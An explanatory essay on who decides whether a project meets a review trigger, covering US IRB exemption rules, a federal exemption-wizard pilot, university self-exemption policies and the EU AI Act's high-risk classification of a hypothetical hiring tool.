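# Who decides whether an AI project meets a review trigger

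## What does it mean to decide that a project needs review?

In an ethics or safety review, people who are not running a project examine it, usually before it starts, to see whether it could harm someone and whether it should go ahead, change or stop. Most rules that require such review apply only to some projects. They contain a review trigger, a condition that a project must meet before review or other legal duties apply. The condition might be that a study involves human subjects, that software helps an employer choose whom to hire, or that a model took more than a set amount of computation to train. Somebody has to decide whether each project meets the condition. If that person wrongly decides that a project does not, it gets no review.

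In the United States, for example, committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) review research on people. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the federal regulations for this research, known as the Common Rule. They require an IRB to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution, and they allow it to approve a study, require changes or refuse it. The Common Rule covers research that participating federal agencies conduct or support, though many institutions apply it to all their research on people. Research is exempt if it fits wholly within one or more of eight listed categories, which include anonymous surveys, ordinary classroom research and taste tests. Exempt studies can generally start without IRB approval, although a few categories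 require a "limited" IRB review of specific points such as privacy.

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that enforces these rules, teaches people to ask three questions in a fixed order. In OHRP's *What Is Human Subjects Research?*, they are whether the activity is research, whether it involves human subjects, and whether it is exempt. If the answer to either of the first two is no, the inquiry ends. People evidently find this hard. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) reports that "When is IRB approval required?" was a common question in its review of emails received between 2020 and 2024.

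### Facts, interpretation and consequence

Deciding whether a project needs review involves establishing the facts about the project, interpreting the trigger and judging whether those facts fall under it, and settling what has to happen next. Each of these three tasks calls for different knowledge, which is easy to overlook because one person often does them all in a single sitting.

Suppose a sociologist plans to interview nurses about mistakes they have made at work. What the interview notes will contain is a question of fact. If nobody could readily identify the nurses from the notes, the study is exempt under the Common Rule. If the notes do identify them, someone must interpret whether disclosing the answers would reasonably expose the nurses to legal liability or damage their finances, employability, educational advancement or reputation. Two careful readers could agree on the facts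 and still disagree about this. If disclosure would do no such damage, the study is exempt. If it would, the study can still be exempt, but only after a limited IRB review of how the sociologist will protect the nurses' privacy.

The sociologist knows better than anyone what the notes will contain, but an administrator who reads such plans every week probably understands the regulations better. Some of the definitions are hard to guess, and a researcher could get them wrong in good faith. In an example from OHRP, an investigator questions mothers only about their newborn babies. Only the babies are human subjects, because a subject is the person whom the information is about.

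A colleague who checks a classification using only the researcher's written description can catch a misreading of the rule, but is unlikely to catch a description that is false or omits a deciding detail. The facts can also change after the decision, and software changes more often than most study protocols do. OHRP warns that a change to an exempt study can end the exemption.

Deciding that a project needs review can have very different consequences. Under the Common Rule alone, they range from no IRB involvement, through a limited check and an "expedited" review by a single experienced member, to a vote of the convened board. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, a high-risk system is one in a category subject to the Act's main safety and documentation duties. The label does not prohibit the product, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission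 guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). But it does bring work and expense, which gives a developer who wants to avoid them a reason to bias the interpretation. That is the main argument for having different people perform the separate acts.

### Triggers that someone can measure and triggers that need judgement

Some triggers are numerical, such as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model or a company's annual revenue. Others are phrases that someone has to apply to a case. Under the Common Rule, an IRB can use expedited review for listed kinds of research unless the reviewer finds "more than minimal risk". Minimal risk means that the likelihood and size of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than those people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. The definition doesn't specify whose daily life is the standard.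 Similarly, whether a hiring tool counts as high-risk in the EU can depend on whether it "materially influences" a decision.

A measurable trigger still needs some interpretation, because somebody has to decide what counts, such as whether to include abandoned training runs in a compute total or a parent company's revenue in a revenue total. Once those rules are settled, honest people with the same records should reach the same answer. But the developer usually holds the records, so an outsider may understand a compute threshold perfectly and have no idea whether a given model crossed it. With a judgement trigger, even outsiders who can examine the whole product may disagree about what the trigger's wording requires.

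Triggers also differ in how well they pick out the projects worth reviewing. A numerical threshold is easy to apply, but it is only a proxy for risk, so a harmless project can exceed it and a dangerous one can stay below it. A standard such as "minimal risk" refers to risk directly, but it gives someone with a stake in the outcome more room to argue about whether a project meets it.

Many triggers fall somewhere between. Much research with existing data comes under the Common Rule only if the information is "identifiable", which means that the investigator knows or could readily work out who the people are. OHRP describes this as depending on context, with no fixed list of identifiers to consult. The meaning of the term also shifts over time, and the rule requires federal agencies to re-examine it at least every four years, with advice from experts in data matching and re-identification.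 The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that advances in AI and large collections of health data have again raised questions about the protections that the rule gives. A study could therefore come to meet the trigger because techniques improved, even if the researcher changed nothing.

### Missed cases and needless referrals

Classification can go wrong in two ways. A missed case is a project that meets the trigger but is classified as not meeting it. A needless referral is a project sent to review although it does not meet the trigger.

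Needless referrals are easier to notice than missed ones. When a project is referred needlessly, the researcher fills in forms, waits, perhaps loses a term or a product launch, and knows whom to complain to. The reviewers can also see from the file that the project did not need review. When a project that needed review is not referred, no reviewer sees it, and the people whom review would have protected seldom know that it should have happened. Often no harm follows, because many of these projects would have passed review anyway. If harm does follow, it may look like bad luck or a bad product, and nobody traces it back to the box someone ticked two years earlier to say that the project did not need review.

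In an invented example, an organisation has 1,000 projects, of which 50 meet the trigger. Staff refer 40 of those 50, along with 60 projects that did not need review. The review office sees 100 files and can calculate that 60 per cent of them were referred unnecessarily. The 10 missed cases are among the 900 projects the office never saw, so someone checking those at random would open about 90 files for each missed case found. An organisation that studies only its own review files will therefore learn a lot about unnecessary referrals and almost nothing about missed cases. I expect this to make rules more lenient over time, at least until a missed case becomes a scandal.

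### The four arrangements

Rule-makers can assign the decision in four basic ways. In self-classification, which research ethics calls self-determination, the researcher or developer decides whether their own project meets the trigger. In institutional screening, someone else in the same organisation makes or confirms the decision. In regulator notification, the developer tells a public authority how it has classified the project, and the authority may object. In an audit of self-assessments, developers classify their own projects and an outside body later checks some of the decisions.

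| Arrangement | Developer or researcher | Institution | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | Learns the rule and applies it candidly to its own project | Offers training or a form, if anything | Writes a trigger that non-specialists can apply |
| Institutional screening | Describes the project fully and waits for an answer | Pays for trained staff who have the standing to say no | Relies on the institution's competence and good faith |
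| Regulator notification | Files its classification and reasons | Makes sure that the filing is accurate | Reads the filings and objects to bad ones in time |
| Audit of self-assessments | Classifies, and keeps a record that a stranger could retrace | Preserves the records and opens them on request | Selects cases, or appoints a body to do so, and acts on errors |

US research institutions usually screen studies themselves. The Common Rule does not specify who decides whether a study is exempt, but OHRP reports that most institutions require investigators to submit their plans to an IRB or research-protection office, and HHS advises against letting investigators decide alone. Federal agency heads, rather than institutions, retain final judgement on whether the Common Rule covers an activity.

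If only developers who consider themselves covered must notify the authority, its filings will not include the missed cases. The authority can find those cases in its filings only if developers who consider themselves outside the rule must file too. An audit has a similar weakness, because the auditor needs a list of projects, and a project whose developer never thought about the rule will not be on it.

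Actual laws mix these elements. Under the AI Act, the provider first decides whether a system on the Act's list is exempt from the high-risk label. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. If it decides the system is exempt, it must still document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, a duty that lawmakers kept in 2026, according to the law-firm briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). National authorities may re-examine the classification afterwards.

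### One hiring tool, four ways of deciding

A hypothetical company of 40 people sells employers software that ranks job applications by how well they match the job description. A recruiter sees the whole list and chooses whom to interview. Under the AI Act, a listed system can fall outside the high-risk category if it does only preparatory work, and the company believes its tool qualifies. The company is wrong under the European Commission's draft reading, which treats a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even when recruiters can override it, but exempts one that only organises CVs in a searchable database. The high-risk rules for such tools apply only from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). This example assumes that the rules already apply and that the Commission's reading is correct.

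Under self-classification, the head of product decides, perhaps after an hour with an outside lawyer. The decision is based on what the company already has: design documents, sales material and its own idea of how customers use the list. The company may not know whether recruiters read all 300 names or stop at the twentieth, and it has little reason to find out. If it wrongly decides that the project doesn't need review, the mistake could last as long as the product does. Rejected applicants see no sign that software ranked them, even if it placed them 212th. Someone outside the company would learn of the mistake only by chance, for instance if an employee spoke up or a large customer's lawyers asked about it before signing.

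With institutional screening, a colleague outside the product team decides. In a company this small, that is probably one compliance manager who reports to the same chief executive as the team. She works from the team's description and can ask for a demonstration. If the team writes that the product "sorts incoming applications", she may well approve it, though ten minutes with the product would show her that it ranks them. She has a real chance of catching the error before launch, which nobody had when the product team decided alone. If she misses it, or if the chief executive overrules her, the knowledge stays inside the company.

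Under regulator notification, the company would send the authority a short statement that its recruitment tool is not high-risk because it only prepares the recruiter's work. The company still makes the first decision, but an official can reject it. The official has only a page or two in the company's own words, and many other filings to read. If the company used the word "ranks" and someone reads the statement, that word should be enough to prompt an objection. If the authority publishes its register, competitors, journalists and prospective customers could also spot the mistake.

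In an audit of self-assessments, the company decides for itself whether its project needs review, records its reasons and starts selling. An auditor may select its file some time later. The auditor can demand far more than a written statement, including access to the software, a trial with test applications, and interviews with customers about how far down the list they read. This gives the auditor better information than any outsider has in the other three versions of the story, but only after the tool has ranked thousands of people. The audit may also never happen. If the auditor picks one file in twenty at random each year, the company has a 95 per cent chance of escaping selection in any one year and about a 77 per cent chance of escaping it for five years running.

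If the product instead only filed CVs in a searchable database, the compliance manager might still treat it as high-risk out of caution. The launch would then slip by months while the company wrote documentation it didn't need. All 40 employees would know about the mistake, and most could name the person who made it.

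## Should researchers be allowed to exempt their own studies?

A simpler version of the hiring company's problem arises in US research ethics. Suppose a sociologist reads the eight exempt categories, decides that her interviews fit one, and starts work without telling an IRB. Federal officials have advised against this for at least fifteen years, but some universities now allow it. The dispute also led to a trial in which researchers and IRBs classified the same studies separately, which provides some evidence on how often they agree.

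### What the federal advice permits

The Common Rule does not say who decides whether a study is exempt, so universities have asked whether anyone besides the investigator must take part. OHRP's answer, published by HHS, is no. The regulations require only that determinations be accurate, "so that non-exempt research ends up being reviewed by an IRB". OHRP still recommends that institutions not let investigators decide on their own, because of the potential for conflict of interest.

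Because a recommendation isn't binding, a university that lets researchers exempt their own studies breaks no federal rule as long as the researchers classify them correctly. A university is in breach if a study is wrongly exempted, even if a large screening office made the decision. HHS makes the final decision on studies that it conducts or supports, so it can overrule a local decision about them, whether a researcher or an IRB made it.

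OHRP also leaves more room for self-exemption than its recommendation suggests. It expects that simply letting investigators decide would "likely risk inaccurate determinations", but it thinks an institution might be able to guard against both conflicts of interest and ignorance of the regulations. Its example is a checklist of easy yes-or-no questions, where certain answers clearly establish that the study is exempt. The researcher files the checklist with supporting documents and can begin the study at once, before anyone has read it. A web form could also work. OHRP's main concern is whether the procedure leads to correct decisions.

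The wording of this advice matches a 2011 archived copy of OHRP's *Exempt Research Determination Frequently Asked Questions*, and the current page still cites the section of the regulations that held the exemptions before the 2018 revision. The advice therefore predates the categories that are exempt only after a limited IRB review. A researcher can use a checklist to recognise that a study needs this review, but cannot carry out the review.

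Universities have turned the same advice into different rules. Wright State University's *Exempt Review Policy* (2019) bars investigators from deciding that a study is exempt. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Exempt Review and Approval* prohibits researchers, and anyone with a conflict of interest in the research, from making the decision alone. Purdue University's *Exemption Determinations* (2020) forbids investigators to decide "entirely independently", but lets the university ask its IRB to write a decision tree for them to complete. Purdue's researchers start with an electronic form based on this approach, and a staff member confirms the result.

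### The case against self-exemption

The conflict of interest usually concerns time rather than money. A researcher may want to collect data before the end of term or before a grant runs out, and a finding of "exempt" removes a source of delay. *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the Federal Register notice that announced the revised Common Rule, summarises comments that federal agencies requested in 2015. Some respondents said that investigators might lean towards exemption to avoid delaying their own work. Even an honest researcher can do this, because hoping that a survey question is harmless makes it easier to believe that it is.

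Respondents also doubted that researchers know enough to make these decisions. Many universities, and the committee that advises the HHS secretary on human research protections, said that in their experience investigators struggle with the judgements required by the survey and interview category. Investigators may have to work out whether disclosing someone's answers could expose that person to criminal or civil liability, a partly legal question that a psychologist or education researcher may never have had to consider. Other respondents warned that information that seems harmless to a researcher could seriously harm the person it describes.

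Celia Fisher, who directs an ethics centre at Fordham University, objected that exemption decisions would fall to people with little training in research ethics. Hurley and Avrakotos, in *Unpacking the NPRM*, quote her argument that regulators should not rely solely on investigators' judgement unless institutions must also provide more training. Otherwise, she wrote, study participants would bear the burden.

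Training and clearer questions can help a researcher who misreads the rule, but they do much less about one who understands it and slants the answers out of self-interest. Researchers who misread the rule may also request too much review as well as too little. Young (2019), in *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs*, cites an IRB supervisor at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia who said that IRBs received some studies for expedited review that could have been exempt. Self-interest does not easily explain why those researchers asked for more review than they needed.

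Some ethics staff fear that researchers who exempt their own studies would miss conversations with staff, a loss that is harder to measure. In *Changes to Common Rule Would Change Exemptions*, an adviser named Stockdale describes researchers who return with questions about consent after learning that their study is exempt. Stockdale worried that researchers using a website would get their answer "and then go away". Exempt studies can still treat people badly, for instance by leaving them unsure whether they may refuse, and a short conversation may prevent that.

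### The case for it

Most exempt research carries about as much risk as everyday life, so supporters of self-exemption argue that waiting for official confirmation delays researchers and does almost nothing for participants. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* makes this case, saying that the burden of extensive review for exempt studies far outweighs the benefit.

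Exempt studies carry little risk, but the risk of self-exemption lies mainly in studies that researchers mistakenly think are exempt. A survey about study habits may be harmless, but that does not make it safe to let the same researcher decide whether a survey about drug use is exempt. Supporters of self-exemption therefore need to show either that few such studies escape review or that those that do usually carry little risk. Some took the second view in 2015, telling the agencies that Common Rule protections add little in surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour.

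The complaint about delay is better grounded, since some respondents reported long waits for exemption decisions. One large research university replied that a well-designed office should need very little time for these cases. If so, the problem is slow screening, and a university could fix that without letting researchers exempt their own studies.

Delay can also harm people outside the study. The 2015 proposal warned that reviewing some surveys and interviews could distract attention from social research that does raise ethical problems. IRB members and staff have limited time, and reviewing a taste test leaves them less of it for a study of trauma survivors.

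Critics also object more broadly to "mission creep", the spread of IRB review into activities and questions it was not created for. Gunsalus and colleagues used the phrase in the journal *Science* in 2006. Some evidence for it comes from a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels, described in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88 per cent of cases, and often asked researchers to alter their study design, which is usually considered outside an IRB's remit. Yet in studies with more than minimal risk, 21 per cent of the reviews did not discuss how to reduce that risk. These were full reviews at large medical institutions, so they do not show how well an office handles exemptions, but they give reason to doubt that more review means more protection.

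The conflict-of-interest argument is also more limited than its proponents tend to acknowledge, because a researcher who would give false answers on an online form could also give them to an IRB office, which usually works from the researcher's own description. Some of the 2015 respondents made this point, although they thought such gaming unlikely. Screening by someone else therefore adds little protection against deliberate misstatement, except that a person reading a full description may notice a contradiction that ticked boxes would hide.

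### The earlier question that researchers already answer

The question of exemption arises only if a project is human subjects research. Universities may let researchers decide whether it is, even though a researcher who wrongly decides that it isn't can avoid review just as completely as one who wrongly claims an exemption.

Brown University's *Human Subjects Research Self-Determination Tool* (2021) is a three-page form that investigators use to decide for themselves whether a project meets the definitions of research and human subjects. If it doesn't, they need not submit anything. The form has an instruction in capitals not to send it to the university's research-protection office unless a sponsor requires documentation, though investigators may keep a copy for their records. OHRP's concern about conflicts of interest in exemption decisions applies here too, because researchers have the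 same reason to interpret the definitions in their own favor.

On Brown's form, researchers first answer whether the project is a systematic investigation meant to produce knowledge that applies beyond the people studied, and then whether they will interact with living people or obtain identifiable private information about them. Even if they answer yes to all of this, a single yes in the last set of questions, on quality improvement and programme evaluation, takes the project outside human subjects research. One of those questions is whether the results will remain specific to the organisation under study. Someone could therefore report on page one that the findings will apply widely, report on page two that they will stay local, and conclude that no review is needed. No IRB administrator sees the form, although one would probably query those answers.

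The line between research and quality improvement causes trouble beyond Brown. A hospital ward that tries a new handover routine and measures the result might be improving its own service, producing general knowledge, or doing both. *Modernizing the Institutional Review Board Process for Implementation Science* reports that the tools for telling the two apart are not standardised, so institutions could differ on when a project must go to an IRB. A project that passes as quality improvement on one of these checklists might not qualify as such if the IRB formally evaluated it.

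These forms can reduce the workload. *Self-Certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* describes an IRB that piloted one in 2013 and saw a steep drop in formal submissions. But submissions would fall whether staff stopped sending in projects that didn't need review or projects that did. An institution could tell which had happened only by checking the projects that staff no longer submit.

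The difference in treatment has a practical defence. Universities produce huge numbers of class exercises, internal surveys and management reports, and no office could confirm that each one is not human subjects research. Exempt studies are fewer and have already been classed as human subjects research. This explains why a university might leave that earlier classification to researchers, but it does not make them any better at it.

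### The federal decision tool that never arrived

In September 2015, HHS and 15 other federal departments and agencies proposed rules for who could decide that a study was exempt. Institutions would have had to either rely on someone who knew the exempt categories and had enough information about the study, or use a decision tool that the government would build. The agencies generally expected investigators not to exempt their own studies without the tool.

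Under the plan, a web form would collect answers about a study and determine whether the study was exempt. According to HHS's summary, the agencies would presume the result correct if the information entered was accurate, and they expected investigators themselves to use the tool in many cases. This presumption would give institutions a "safe harbor", meaning protection from federal blame for relying on the result. Each university could still decide whether to adopt the tool and who could use it.

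The presumption divided responsibility sensibly. The government would have interpreted the rule, which researchers do badly, and researchers would have stated the facts of their studies, which they know best. But any such form depends on accurate answers, so the safe harbour it offers is of little use unless someone sometimes checks them. The agencies asked whether investigators could easily contrive their answers and whether exemption decisions should be audited, but they did not propose requiring audits.

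About 280 comments addressed this part of the proposal, split roughly evenly between support and opposition. A large majority complained that they could not respond properly because the agencies had not shown them a tool. Supporters wanted a single version for all agencies, tested before anyone relied on it. Some critics said the categories were so nuanced that even experienced IRB staff might struggle with them, and others doubted that federal approval would protect a university if an injured participant sued.

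The same proposal would have moved some low-risk activities, including many surveys and interviews, out of the Common Rule, and they would have needed no administrative or IRB review. The agencies asked whether investigators could be relied on to decide which projects qualified. One respondent strongly supported letting investigators decide. Most who answered thought investigators should not have sole responsibility, and one suggested a screening system to check whether they were deciding correctly.

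The final rule, published in January 2017, contained neither the tool nor the new class of excluded activities. The agencies wrote that they still believed a well-designed and tested tool could work, and promised a separate public notice if they developed one. Stockdale was delighted, and told Relias Media that the tool had been "a terrible idea" and would have created a compliance problem (*Common Rule Change Took Six Years to Complete*).

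At the same time, the agencies dropped a less controversial proposal to make institutions record each exempt study's name, its investigator and the exemption category that applied. The final rule does not require institutions to document exemption decisions, although OHRP recommends it. An institution can therefore let researchers exempt their own studies without keeping a record that they did so, which leaves later auditors with no list of those studies.

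### What happened when researchers tried a form

While the agencies were drafting their proposal, universities were already testing a similar tool. The Federal Demonstration Partnership is a group of 10 federal agencies and 154 research institutions that works to reduce the paperwork for federal grants. In 2014 it began piloting an online questionnaire, which it called a wizard, based closely on OHRP's decision charts. Ten universities volunteered and had supplied 542 cases by the time the pilot ended in 2017. Each case went through the wizard, which took investigators less than 15 minutes on average, and the university's IRB also reviewed it independently.

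Schneider and McCutcheon reported in 2018 that the wizard fully processed 264 cases and matched the IRB's answer in 81 per cent of them. Most of the cases it did not fully process fell into two groups. It flagged roughly 30 per cent of all cases for possible concerns such as vulnerable participants (children or prisoners, for example) or a conflicting relationship (such as a teacher studying her own students). It flagged another 120 because the answers suggested that the investigator had misunderstood "research" or "human subjects". The table shows approximate numbers of cases, calculated from the reported percentages.

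| Outcome in the wizard | Approximate number of cases | Share of the 542 |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer, same as the IRB's | 214 | 39% |
| Full answer, different from the IRB's | 50 | 9% |
| Flagged for vulnerable people, relationships or other concerns | 163 | 30% |
| Flagged for apparent confusion over definitions | 120 | 22% |

(The rows add up to slightly more than 542 because the 30 per cent is rounded.)

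The wizard thus settled only about half of the cases. Stopping to get help with the others is safe, and a university could still save a good deal of work on the cases the wizard did settle. But the 81 per cent figure covers only the cases that remained after the wizard had set aside many of the awkward ones, so it is weak evidence of how researchers would do across everything they might want to exempt.

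The 120 cases of confusion are probably the most useful finding for anyone designing a rule. More than a fifth of the cases showed signs of trouble with the two definitions that Brown asks researchers to apply on their own. These investigators had a structured questionnaire, and it is hard to see why they would do better with less help.

The Association for Psychological Science also reports that agreement might have been as high as 94 per cent, a figure that counts two kinds of disagreement as matches. In at least 10 cases the university applied stricter criteria than the federal rules require, and in up to 23 the investigator had misunderstood the exempt categories. Adding all 33 to the 214 matches gives 247 of 264.

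The adjustment for stricter local rules is reasonable, because the wizard was supposed to apply the federal ones. Setting aside cases in which the user misunderstood a category is fair when judging whether the wizard's logic is sound, but not when deciding whether to let researchers exempt their own studies, because they might make the same mistakes. If only the 10 stricter-rule cases are added to the agreements, the agreement rate is about 85 per cent.

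The Association's account does not separate missed cases from needless referrals. At least 10 of the roughly 50 came from universities being stricter than the law, so at most about 40, or 15 per cent of the 264, can have been missed cases under the federal rules. The true number could be far lower, but it was probably not zero, because in the pilot the wizard did not screen properly for sensitive information, such as reports of crime or drug use, when researchers were also collecting data that could identify people.

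The pilot could not test the conflict-of-interest objection because every case also went to an IRB, so investigators could not have escaped review by distorting their answers. To find out whether researchers distort their answers when they would benefit from it, a university would have to let the form's decision stand and check some of the studies afterwards.

### Is the IRB's answer the right one?

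The pilot treated a match with the IRB as success, but IRBs make mistakes too. A researcher who disagrees with an IRB about an exemption is sometimes right, and both may be wrong even when they agree.

The wizard's accuracy, given 81 per cent agreement with the IRB, depends on how often the IRB is right. Suppose the wizard gives the correct answer with probability *w* and the IRB with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *wr* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*). If they agree 81 per cent of the time, the wizard is right 81 per cent of the time if the IRB is always right, and about 89 per cent of the time if the IRB is right only 90 per cent of the time.

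The wizard's errors and the IRBs' errors are unlikely to be independent. The wizard follows OHRP's charts, and IRB staff also learn from OHRP's guidance, so they may share some misreadings, which would raise agreement without improving accuracy. Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. If IRBs considered 80 per cent of the 264 studies exempt, a form that marked every study exempt would have agreed with them in 80 per cent of cases while missing every study that needed review. An agreement rate is therefore weak evidence without separate figures for exempt and non-exempt studies.

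IRBs can review the same study in different ways. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, tracked how 14 hospitals handled a study that asked nurses to note small operational failures on their wards and complete a survey. One hospital accepted the coordinating university's approval. Of the 13 that reviewed the study themselves, 11 used expedited review and two sent it to a full board. The chance that two of those 13, picked at random, used the same route is about 72 per cent.

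Despite these differences, none of the hospitals treated the study as exempt. They had unusual help, because the coordinating university had already approved the study by expedited review and gave every site a standard protocol and an application template. The authors credit this support for much of the consistency. One low-risk study also cannot show how IRBs handle harder ones.

The hospitals' agreement doesn't prove they were right, either. The nurses were adults reporting anonymously on problems at work, which sounds close to the exempt category for surveys. There may have been good reasons to review the study, including the risk that supervisors would press staff to join, which the boards did raise. But if the federal rules allowed an exemption, a researcher who claimed one would have been correct despite disagreeing with all 14 hospitals.

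Institutions also set their own rules. Purdue has added an exempt category for research that is not federally funded or regulated. It covers studies that combine a harmless behavioural task with a single physical measurement, such as a reading from a heart-rate monitor. The federal category for such tasks covers only spoken or written responses and audiovisual recordings. The same experiment could therefore be exempt at Purdue and need IRB review at a university that applies the federal categories to everything. Neither university would be making a mistake, but a tool trained on one university's decisions would look unreliable at the other.

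IRBs can also make the dangerous mistake of requiring too little review. Patel and colleagues describe a well-known project to reduce bloodstream infections in Michigan hospitals, which the Johns Hopkins IRB had considered exempt. After the results appeared, OHRP indicated that Hopkins and the hospitals should have obtained full IRB approval and patients' consent. If a researcher had made the same decision alone, instead of a board of experienced reviewers, critics would probably have cited it as proof that researchers cannot be trusted.

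A better test would give the same cases to researchers, several IRBs and a small expert panel. A form that agrees with an IRB 85 per cent of the time performs about as well as the present system if two IRBs agree with each other at the same rate, but much worse if they agree 98 per cent of the time. Without this comparison, the pilot cannot show whether researchers using a form do as well as IRBs or worse.

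### How universities allow it now

The pilot does support letting researchers exempt only simple studies, using a form that sends difficult ones to the IRB. The Federal Demonstration Partnership reached much the same conclusion. It limited a revised wizard to surveys, questionnaires, interviews, classroom research and the reuse of existing data, and rewrote its explanations of "research" and "human subjects". It also moved the questions that would rule a study out to the start, so in one demonstration an investigator learned in under four minutes that a project was ineligible. The revised wizard also referred studies for review if they collected identifying details together with information on topics such as drug use, mental illness, crime or immigration status.

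A second trial compared the revised form's answers with those of IRB staff. Temple University's *IRB Wizard*, a page written before the trial had any results, lists Harvard, New York University and the universities of Michigan and Washington among the participants. The Partnership intended to let universities run the wizard on their own systems if the trial succeeded.

Some universities already let researchers exempt their own studies. UC Irvine's *Streamlining IRB Exempt Research Review* (2018) announced that from 2 April 2018 lead researchers could exempt ordinary educational research, surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour without IRB review. They still had to go to the IRB if they were recruiting children, prisoners or their own students, using health or student records, deceiving participants, working abroad, or collecting names alongside information that could damage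 someone's finances or reputation. The same applied if they had a financial conflict of interest, but the university did not count wanting to start quickly as such a conflict.

Four years later, the university had widened the practice. UC Irvine's *IRB Review of Human Subjects Research* (2022) lets researchers exempt their own studies in four of the eight federal categories, including some reuse of existing data. It adds undocumented people to the exclusions but drops several of the 2018 items, including deception and the combination of names with sensitive information. That combination was the weakness the pilot had found in the first wizard. Federal rules still require limited IRB review before some of these studies can be exempt. Unless Irvine's electronic form asks about this requirement, researchers have to know about it and not exempt those studies themselves.

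If a researcher sends the IRB a study that qualifies for self-exemption, UC Irvine now returns it for the researcher to decide, and it treats a completed self-determination as official confirmation from the IRB. In *Neuropsychiatric complications and associated management in adolescent and young adult cancer survivors*, Agapito, Ng and colleagues state that their analysis of existing health data went through Irvine's self-determination and that they neither needed nor sought ethical approval. The data was already de-identified and the team had never contacted the participants, so this looks like the kind of study the system is for.

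UC Merced's *Self Exemption Determination* (2022) adopts much of the Irvine policy, and one note still refers to Irvine's health staff. It is more cautious in places and does not allow self-exemption for studies of self-harm, suicide, illegal behaviour and other sensitive topics, or for studies that target pregnant women for recruitment.

Iowa State University has added a check that the two California campuses' policies do not include. Under its *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024), the researcher and the head of department sign a form that contains only closed questions. The researcher must then describe the study in ordinary prose, and receives the certificate as soon as they submit the description. The university compares the two accounts and revokes the exemption if they conflict. This check takes little of the researcher's time, and it can catch someone who ticked "no" to sensitive topics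 but then described interviewing people about their drug use. Staff may also select a study for monitoring after it begins.

Iowa State does not use the wizard for research with outside funding, because HHS and the other federal agencies have final authority over the studies they support and could overrule the university's automated decisions. The university also describes the written comparison as temporary and plans to reduce or drop it once the form has proved accurate. The guidance does not specify what error rate would count as accurate.

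## What does screening by the institution add, and can AI organisations do it?

Iowa State lets a study begin and checks the researcher's account of it afterwards. At most US universities, staff confirm that a study is exempt before anyone collects data. Checking beforehand takes staff time and delays harmless studies, so its value depends on how many mistakes the staff catch. Some AI funders, conferences and companies now run similar checks, though not all of their reviewers are as free to say no as a university office is.

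### How a screening office works

The University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* describes one such process. An investigator first uses a self-assessment tool to see whether her study might be exempt. If it might, she fills in an application. The opening questions rule out studies that cannot qualify, and the rest lead her to a worksheet for each exempt category she wants to claim. Staff in the university's compliance office then check her answers against the conditions for each category. They can ask for more detail or direct her to the forms for ordinary review. A board member takes part only if the study needs a limited IRB review of its privacy and confidentiality safeguards.

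The research may start only after the office is satisfied and issues a formal letter. The investigator must still report later changes. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions* also tell her to use the tool again when she amends the study, so if she adds questions about drug use in June, she checks whether an exemption that was correct in March still applies.

Under this arrangement the investigator supplies the facts and a first guess, and staff who know the regulations interpret them. The compliance office staff don't benefit if the survey starts a week sooner.

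### What staff catch and what they miss

A supervisor whom Young interviewed said that perhaps 10 per cent of the studies that researchers submit as exempt at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia do not qualify. Studies of patients' charts are the most common kind. The supervisor thought that investigators generally want the lowest level of oversight, while a retired IRB director blamed definitions that are hard to understand. Someone at the hospital reads about ten files to find one that needs more review. Without this screening, most of the studies that do not qualify would presumably have gone ahead as exempt.

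Institutions also exempt studies that they should have reviewed. *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* used OHRP's decision charts to work out how much review each of 313 IRB-approved protocols needed. Its assessments matched nearly all the decisions to use full-board or expedited review. But of the 60 protocols that the institutions had treated as exempt, 10 needed IRB review, four of them by the full board. Because 60 is a small number, the true share of exempted protocols that needed review could be anywhere from about 9 to 28 per cent, even if those 60 were a random sample.

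An exemption is therefore not reliable just because an office has confirmed it. It may still be more reliable than one the investigator decided alone, but we cannot tell the size of any difference from these figures, because they come from different institutions with different mixes of studies.

### What the check costs

The most visible cost is salaries. According to *Self-Certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research*, the University of Wisconsin-Madison once needed a full-time reviewer just to decide whether quality-improvement and similar projects counted as research. The people running those projects also lost time, since many had never used the IRB's electronic system. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, unnecessary IRB delays also harm the public, and some occur because institutions make too little use of the exempt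 category.

Loe, Winkelman and Robertson (2016), in *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research*, examined the policies of 50 leading US research institutions, chosen by the amount of funding each received from the National Institutes of Health. They found a pattern of "over-compliance", in which institutions require more review than the law does. Many institutions often put exempt research through the same process as non-exempt research. The extent of this is hard to measure because many of the 50 had no clearly stated policy on exempt studies, and Loe and colleagues cautioned that one of their counts might be too high.

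"Over-compliance" seems a harsh word for an office that only confirms exemptions, since OHRP recommends that someone other than the investigator decide whether a study is exempt. The University of Rochester's *RSRB (IRB) Exemptions* requires every exempt study to go to the board, but once the board has confirmed the exemption, the researcher need not report again unless the study changes or new information appears. That is a modest burden if the board answers quickly. The criticism is stronger where an interview study has to go through the same forms and queue as a drug trial.

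Universities have a reason to err on the side of review, because they suffer if a missed case becomes a scandal, while researchers bear most of the delay from a needless referral. An administrator at the University at Albany told Young that if a study goes wrong, the university will be in the headlines, and that fear of lawsuits leads some institutions to review studies that the rules exempt.

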